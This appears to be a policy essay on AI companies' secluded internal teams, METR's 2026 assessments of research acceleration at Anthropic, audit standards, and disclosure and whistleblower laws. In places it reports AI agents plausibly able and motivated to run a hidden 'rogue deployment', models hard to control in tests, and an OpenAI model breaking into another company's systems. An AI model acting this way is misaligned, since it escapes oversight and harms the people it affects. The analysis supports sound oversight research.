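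Google needed about 300 people to build Dragonfly, and The Intercept learned of it from a source who objected to the censorship. Suppose each person on a project has a 1 in 50 chance (an invented figure) of taking an objection outside it. With 300 people, at least one almost certainly will. With 30 people and many AI agents, the chance falls to about 45%, and managers can lower it further by picking the 30 carefully. Small teams are a good defence against theft for the same reason, so a company that shrinks a project to keep spies out also loses most of the people who might have objected to it.

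A dozen people would struggle to train a frontier model unnoticed, because training still takes a very large computing site and many staff to build and run it. Other people have to pay for the chips, allocate them, supply the power and repair what breaks. But most of those people can see how much computing a project uses and not what it is for, and one more large job may not attract much attention at a company that runs them all the time. A team that only uses a finished model also needs a much smaller share of the chips.

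Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's recent speed-up. If so, Anthropic sped up partly by adding people, which gives the objection some support because the argument about small groups predicts the opposite.

Code is also a poor measure of research. According to the October filing, each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, while METR estimates that the speed-up in the models themselves is about twofold. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled how the two might be related. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on everything else, and each result needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many results, and would need only twice as much code. A 45-fold increase must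 therefore mean that the other half of the week has sped up too, or that engineers are writing a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling. One commenter on his post described something like the second case, in which a team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

An AI model might also refuse to help with something wrong, as a person might. That would be a useful check if people outside the team helped decide what the model refuses to do. But a secluded team that trains the model itself can train it not to refuse.

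By Anthropic's figures, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August, so people still mattered a great deal, but that may not last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027. Six months of fast growth is little data to extrapolate from, but if a board waits for more, the number of people who could warn it may already have fallen.

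### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its Frontier Risk Report was the most rigorous independent study of catastrophic risks from AI to date. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. METR could read the models' chains of thought as well as their answers. One tester also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

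In the report, METR examined whether AI agents working inside an AI company might deliberately cause harm there. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (how much room the company's precautions left them). METR thought it plausible that the agents had both the ability and a motive to set up a "rogue deployment" on a minimal scale, in which they would operate on their own with no human aware of it. It did not claim that any agent had done this.

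METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's announcement. This makes it hard for anyone outside METR and the companies to tell what each of the four withheld. If the public version gives a detail about one company but not another, the second may have refused permission, or METR may have found nothing there worth reporting.

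The report's definition of a rogue deployment leaves out most of what a secluded team might do. If twelve employees ran a thousand agents without the board or the internal reviewers knowing, the deployment would not be rogue in METR's sense, because the employees would know about it. METR had good reason to start with the models, since people are unlikely to report a risk that nobody intends. But a company could do well on every question in the report and still have a project that its directors had never heard of.

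### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second study examined a single company, Anthropic, in much more depth. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic also shared measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

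Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer. It therefore depended on Anthropic to measure those models correctly, in a way it had not in May.

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Its main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

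The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. After weighing this with evidence METR could not publish, most of the METR team settled on about two for well-specified tasks, and said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were less sure about messier work, which is harder to grade.

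METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI raised that to 2 times. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

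Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of the unreleased internal models make that much harder to believe. An outsider who plotted every public release could therefore have reached a different conclusion from an insider without either making a mistake.

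### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the removed information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR lists the kinds of evidence it could not describe, which include estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become) and details of bottlenecks.

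*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The missing details on bottlenecks are especially unfortunate because this is probably the assessment's most important claim for anyone deciding how to respond, and readers have to take it largely on trust.

Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is fairly good. A rival that learned which part of training was improving fastest would know where to put its own researchers, and people who worry about the speed of AI development have particular cause to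 avoid that. The reason would be much weaker for withholding who may use a model or who approved it, because those facts wouldn't help a rival train anything.

METR did not endorse the reasoning. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but they show that it had several reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

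The headline result wasn't bad for Anthropic either. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Many investors would find a doubling in research speed attractive, even though it alarms people worried about losing control of AI. The assessment is therefore little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that was simply embarrassing.

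### The August risk report

METR's criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a better test, because METR could compare the public version with a private one. Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

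The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. The company's public wording was narrowly accurate, but it was a firm "not yet", while its private wording was closer to "probably not". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the dramatic acceleration threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had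 met its threshold for accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models.

METR (2026) had made a more basic complaint in May, when it wrote in its original review that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. By August Anthropic had better evidence, and METR disagreed only with how the company described it in public. METR could notice this later problem only because it had read both versions.

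### Who may use the strongest models

Neither study contains much information about people and structure, and METR learned most of it incidentally while measuring other things.

The most useful detail is that METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that it could compare those models with the public ones. Anthropic evidently opens powerful internal models to most of its staff at some point, which is reassuring about the risk of a small group keeping them to itself. An informal Slack poll in October also suggests broad access. The staff who voted estimated their own speed-up from the strongest internal model at about 12 times, on average. METR reasonably treated this as very loose evidence of speed, but the people who answered must at least have been able to use the model.

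An outsider who knew the date of general access could tell when the period of restricted access ended, but not when it began or who had used the model in the meantime. Suppose Harbour, the twelve-person team from the earlier examples, finishes a model in March and the rest of the company gets it in June. For three months, only those twelve people have the company's strongest model, and they can use it to help develop its successor. If AI doubles the speed of research, they can do six months' worth of research in that time, and their head start grows with each generation of models.

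It also matters which version of a model people can use. Companies often keep "helpful-only" models, which they have trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies in a survey whether they restrict these models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. METR's findings on acceleration do not depend on the answer, but it is one of the first things worth knowing for a board, because a model's refusal might have been one of the few checks on the person using it.

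METR came closest to a question about power when it planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, such as the difficulty of classifying work that serves both purposes. But how a company divides its chips is a good record of what its leaders have actually decided, and it is harder to make look good than a policy document.

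METR saw headcounts and talked to about fifteen employees, but it published no account of who approves a training run, who can give a new group of staff access to a model, or who can stop either. Anthropic presumably knows all of this.

### What insiders know

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all.

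The companies did not deny there was a problem. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

These models are what Pozen calls shallow secrets. The public knows they exist, partly because the companies have shown off what they can do. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Outsiders do not know how the models behaved in testing, how many employees object to them, or what the executives replied. Unnamed sources are a poor guide to how many employees object, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter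 than others do, and some of Axios's sources on the debate came from outside the two companies.

Even so, the account suggests that knowledge of the models has spread well beyond a few secluded teams, at least far enough for employees to have a proper argument. That is healthier than Dragonfly, where most of Google's employees didn't know enough to argue. But several employees told Axios that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and others feared that the executives would choose profit over safety. An employee who knows about a danger but cannot persuade anyone with authority is in much the same position as Yonatan Zunger was with his privacy report.

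Keeping the strongest models inside the company would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but almost everything the public learned about those models would have to come from the company, its employees or the evaluators it let in.

### How thorough an audit could be

Financial auditors read a company's confidential records each year and publish a conclusion that investors can use without seeing the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed similar audits for AI companies. An auditor would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses models it never releases.

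Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can place in them. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

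By this scale, METR's May report looks like a strong example of AAL-1. METR tested the models itself and saw some non-public information at four companies, but it focused on one kind of risk. The autumn assessment at Anthropic partly met AAL-2. It included the sort of access that level calls for, through interviews and internal data, but METR relied on Anthropic's own measurements, the company could refuse requests, and the study addressed one question about research speed instead of the company's risks as a whole. An AAL-2 auditor would find it hard to accept losing the compute check, because the proposal lists compute allocation and governance records among the things auditors should see.

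The redactions affect the level less than one might expect, because Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get only a summary or a redacted version, as long as the board, the executives and in some cases regulators get the full report. A director who read METR's unredacted findings could ask about the bottlenecks even if nobody outside the company could. Mowshowitz would rather not leave this to the directors, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

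Some of the proposal's many contributors work at organisations that would do the auditing, including three at METR and others at Apollo Research and Transluce. But their suggestions would also restrict auditors, who would have to disclose their financial relationships. Staff would have to wait for a cooling-off period before moving from an auditor to a company it had audited, or from the company to the auditor. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

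Anthropic moved closer to the proposal in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Evaluators who can look things up themselves depend much less on what executives choose to show them.

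But an evaluator with only an ordinary employee's access could not open a tented project's files at OpenAI or enter TBD Lab at Meta. To examine a secluded team, she needs more access than most employees have, or at least a list of the projects her account can't access and someone outside those projects who can approve her requests.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies do not make the kind of standardised claims that an auditor could check, and standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on the private judgement of a few evaluators. On that view, the redactions at Anthropic did harm beyond inconveniencing readers, because other researchers could not learn from METR's reasoning or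 correct it.

This is a serious problem for audits of how dangerous a model is, but much less so for audits of who controls it. No new science is needed to find out who had permission to use a model in March, who approved its training run or whether the safety staff were cleared for the project. Companies that restrict access to their models normally keep records of whom they gave access to, and auditors in other industries routinely check such records. Auditors would still have to make sure that the records covered every model, and an inventory of weights like Meta's would help with that.

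## What laws and proposals require companies to disclose

METR saw only what the companies agreed to show it. Regulators can require companies to disclose some information, mostly under three laws. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already binds companies that offer the most advanced models there, and most of them have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

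Legislators and regulators wrote these three texts to address dangerous models rather than hidden teams, and none of the texts requires an organisation chart. Any information companies must disclose about a secluded team comes indirectly, through rules about risk.

### California's SB 53

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

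A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The law counts a model as deployed only when the company makes it available to a third party. If Harbour's company keeps its new model for its own programmers, it does not have to publish this report.

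The framework, which the law requires the company to publish, must also describe how the company reviews the risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally, and how it manages the risk of a model getting around its overseers. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The office must let only staff who need the summaries see them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

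The law's only requirement about who is responsible for risk is that a company describe its "internal governance practices", which it can probably do by listing a few job titles and committees. The law doesn't require companies to disclose anything about their shareholders.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. If nobody is hurt, a model's break-in to another company's systems, like the one by OpenAI's model in July 2026, may not qualify unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

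Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Violations include missing a report, making a misleading statement about risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The framework rule is probably the most useful against seclusion. If a company has promised that its safety staff will assess every model before wide internal use, hiding a model from them breaks the law. However, because the company writes the framework, it can choose to promise less.

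### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, much the same framework and the same quarterly summaries. Companies send the summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and need its agreement to use any other schedule. They have 72 hours to report an incident. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

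The main addition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if something important changes. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and few large listed companies have such an owner. Mark Zuckerberg owns far less than half of Meta's shares but controls most of the votes, so whether Meta would have to list him depends on how the office interprets a "beneficial" interest.

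The statement must also name three people who will answer officials' questions. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but will leave out these contacts' details.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to file the statement, or to correct a false one, costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The office's power to make rules may matter more. It can consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could perhaps ask for a list of internal models without new legislation.

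### The European code

The AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these models. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

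Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and X has signed this chapter, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing reduces a company's paperwork and legal uncertainty. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

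A company that has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its risk framework within five business days of approving the framework. By the time it releases a model, it must normally also provide a detailed Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires. At most, it has to publish summaries of these documents.

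The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and what access and resources its own evaluators had. An official could therefore learn if the safety staff had three days with a finished model and never saw the training data. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The report should also cover material changes in the risks. The code's examples include a model whose chain of thought is harder for people to read. OpenAI would presumably have had to consider whether to report Astra's design as such a change.

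The code is much more specific than the American laws about who is responsible for risks. A company must define who oversees the risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who assures the board that it is adequate, and must describe this arrangement in its framework. The code calls managing a risk "ownership", a term unrelated here to shareholding, which the chapter does not cover. The code presumes that a company complies if a board committee oversees the risks, executives such as the head of research manage them, and another executive, who does not run research or products, monitors them.

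The company must also give these people suitable resources, including "access to information and knowledge". This is the closest any of the three texts comes to a rule about project clearance. An executive whose job is to monitor a model's risks, but who cannot get clearance for the project, lacks a resource the code lists.

The same code supports some kinds of seclusion. Its measures for companies include restricting entry to sensitive workplaces, limiting how many people have the least restricted access to unreleased weights, and keeping a secure registry of where copies are stored. TBD Lab's badge-controlled room would be consistent with these measures, but nothing in the code calls for leaving names off the organisation chart.

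The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a company to withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can punish a company just for refusing a request for information, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The AI Office says it will try technical discussions with companies first, so outsiders may not see these powers used often.

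### Would they reveal a team like TBD Lab?

Suppose all three texts applied in full to a company with a team like Meta's. They would reveal roughly this:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the team exists | No | No | Only if the company mentions it to the AI Office |
| Who leads it | No | No, unless the leader is a named contact | Possibly, by job title, to the AI Office |
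| Who reviews its work | In outline, to the public | In outline, to the public | By role, and with what access, to the AI Office |

Meta's published framework gives the chief AI officer a main role in approving models, but SB 53 does not require Meta to disclose that the same person, Alexandr Wang, also leads TBD Lab. The three contacts New York requires will probably be lawyers or compliance staff, who may know no more about the lab than other Meta employees.

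The European code would change Meta's arrangement more than it would expose it. To benefit from the code's presumption, Meta would need a senior executive other than Wang, with no responsibility for research or products, to monitor the risks. The Director of Alignment and Risk might not qualify, because Wang supervises the director and the code specifies a member of the executive management.

These rules require disclosure to regulators and the public, so they would not put the lab's members back on the organisation chart or make it easier for Meta's own privacy lawyers to trace a dataset to a researcher.

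### Who can report a hidden project

When a company leaves something out of its reports, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Nor may it use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

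Covered employees can take concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so this section would not help an OpenAI researcher who took even a serious concern only to METR.

An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules are fairly favorable to the employee, because companies rarely write down that they are retaliating.

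Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on any investigation. At least once a quarter, developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors. This gives a board one way to learn about a project the executives have not mentioned. Developers do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, although the law does not clearly forbid them from doing so. Meta's planned procedure, which sends every complaint to the chief AI officer, would be easier to trust if it made the same exception.

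Nadia, the hypothetical safety researcher with no clearance for her company's new model, is probably a covered employee, since her job is to catch models before they misbehave. She would struggle to describe a specific danger from a model she has never seen, but she could more easily spot a breach of the company's own safety framework. If the framework requires a safety review before extensive internal use, and she finds programmers relying on a model that nobody in her department has heard of, she could report a violation without knowing how the model works. She might be wrong, because a colleague with clearance could have tested it without telling her, but she would still have reasonable cause.

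People who know more about a model may have less protection under SB 53 when they report its dangers. A researcher who trains the model inside a secluded team may have no responsibility for assessing its risks, and an infrastructure engineer who notices an unexplained training run almost certainly has none. Both must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and they keep the right to report violations of SB 53. But SB 53's own protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule does not cover them. The law would work better against secluded teams if it covered everyone who works on a frontier model.

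New York's act has no whistleblower section. The European code says it is a sign of a healthy risk culture when a company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities, and it leaves the EU's general whistleblower directive in place. The experts who chaired the drafting thought the existing protection was too limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that allows anonymous reporting.

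### A company with nothing to sell

A whole company can be secluded. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024, and the company said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors had given it billions of dollars by the time The Wall Street Journal reported, in 2025, that the company discouraged employees from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles and required candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container before an interview.

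If such a company trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold but sold nothing, California would class it as a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and it would be barred from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk or punishing covered employees for protected reports. But it would not need a framework, quarterly summaries or an anonymous reporting channel. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the company could conceal an incident without risking a fine under SB 53. It would also not have to publish a report, because it never releases the model. New York would not require it to register, so the state would not learn who owned it.

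California's legislature originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The change exempts more mid-sized companies, but a company with no revenue falls below both thresholds. An investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the company. Harbour would be covered if it were part of a company with Meta's revenue, even if it earned nothing itself.

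A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms the cost of compliance, and most companies with little revenue cannot afford to train a frontier model. The threshold works badly for the few that can, because a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can presumably also pay someone to write a quarterly summary.

European law has no such threshold, and the Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It is doubtful whether this requirement applies to an American company that offers nothing in Europe. Companies must submit the detailed Model Report only when they put a model on the market, and the code lets small and medium-sized companies provide less detail.

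By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" companies. It could recommend counting the money a company has raised or spends on computing, as well as its revenue.

### What regulators still cannot see

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) examined the three texts and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It found three gaps, and neither New York's later amendments nor Europe's new enforcement powers have fully closed any of them.

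It is unclear what the rules cover. The American state laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside a company, but do not define the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but refers to general-purpose models mainly when a company places them on the market, so it is unclear whether it covers models used only internally. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would still fall under the Act, because one of its recitals treats a model as being on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Nobody has tested this reading. The Act's exemption for scientific research is probably too narrow to include commercial model development.

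Disclosures can also go out of date because internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March, the model may be able to do far more than the assessment described. If the company judged each change too small to matter, none of them would have triggered a new disclosure. The next quarterly summary might mention the difference, but officials would get only the company's description, not the test results behind it.

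The last gap, and the most important for secluded teams, is that regulators cannot easily find out which internal models exist. Customers complain about public models, researchers test them and journalists write about them, but internal models leave almost no such evidence. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. New York's register will solve part of this problem by identifying companies, but not their internal models. In Europe, the AI Office may have only a high-level framework for an unreleased model.

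The AI Office can now demand more information, and it can probably ask a company for a list of its internal models without already knowing what is on it. A general request like this is harder to evade than one about a single project. But officials need some way to notice when a list is incomplete, which is why Kwon and Casper consider whistleblowers essential.

### Telling a few people, and telling how many

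In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues proposed rules that companies could adopt for themselves. The group, mostly from Apollo Research, included Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Under the proposal, companies would tier access to their strongest internal models. Selected staff with security clearance, such as security researchers, would have full access, while sales staff, for example, would have little or none. Access would narrow as models became more capable.

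Stix and colleagues propose that an internal team test each model before anyone uses it and report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board would decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it and for what. It could also read usage logs, audit access permissions and call in outside experts. Stix and colleagues would prefer its members to be independent people from outside the company or, for models that affect national security, government officials. Staff with access and relevant government agencies would receive a description of the model's abilities and the access rules.

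Without the board, the tiers would make a secluded team more secluded and increase its head start over the rest of the company. Stix and colleagues also worry about such concentrations of power, and recommend developing tests of whether a model would help someone stage a coup. They rely on the board to prevent this, so the tiers make sense only if the board is really independent. They concede that a company might be able to overrule or disband the board, and cite OpenAI's experience with its own directors.

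In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose their internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Companies would also disclose roughly how many employees can use the models, how senior those employees are, and whether the company gives them different levels of access. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly, with a general version for the public and a detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators.

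Even an approximate count of users would be informative. Harbour's company could report in April that 12 people, mostly senior researchers, were using its strongest model, and in July that 3,000 people of all ranks were. Readers would learn that a small group had sole access to the model for about three months, but not who was in the group or how the model worked.

Charnock and colleagues leave the number of people with access off their list of four priorities, which they chose for offering large benefits with little burden or risk. The priorities are the worrying behaviour a company monitors for, how far its internal models surpass its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. All four are worth knowing, but the number of people with access is probably easier to produce than most of them, because the company should already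 have the access records. It also deserves higher priority because outsiders can do little to estimate it.

### Trade secrets, spies and cost

Companies can reasonably object that some of these disclosures would help their competitors. Reporting a sudden shift of computing power to an internal project might reveal a new training run months before a release, and rivals might speed up their own in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication, giving general figures, or giving the details only to regulators. Kwon and Casper note that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already show officials confidential material. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let companies remove trade secrets from published documents, provided they explain as far as they can what they removed and why.

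These replies are convincing for access numbers and reviewers' job titles, which reveal almost nothing about how a company trains its models, but less so for the test results and methods that Kwon and Casper suggest regulators could require. Competitors might learn a lot from those, and AI companies would want to hire any official who understood them well enough to check them.

Disclosure also creates an espionage risk, because a regulator that collects secrets becomes a target. California's emergency office is unlikely to guard its files as carefully as an AI company guards its weights. A spy would gain little from learning that 200 people can use a model, but a lot from a list of their names. This is a good reason to ask companies for numbers and job levels, and to let officials inspect the names at the company's offices if they need them.

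The cost is harder to judge because Charnock and colleagues did not calculate it. They expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse existing test results and safety documents. This seems plausible. If a company finds it expensive to list its internal models, its board should want to know about that problem.

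Compulsory disclosure might discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company can disclose less by assessing less. The law limits this by requiring a framework for assessing those risks and penalising large companies that do not follow it. Asking companies who has access gives them less reason to avoid looking, because they have to control access anyway.

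Requiring companies to report does not guarantee that their reports are true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a published framework is a written record that others can use against them later. That is too optimistic about the American penalties. A company might well pay $1 million to keep a rival from learning about a model, but a European fine of 3% of turnover would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

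### Federal law and the states

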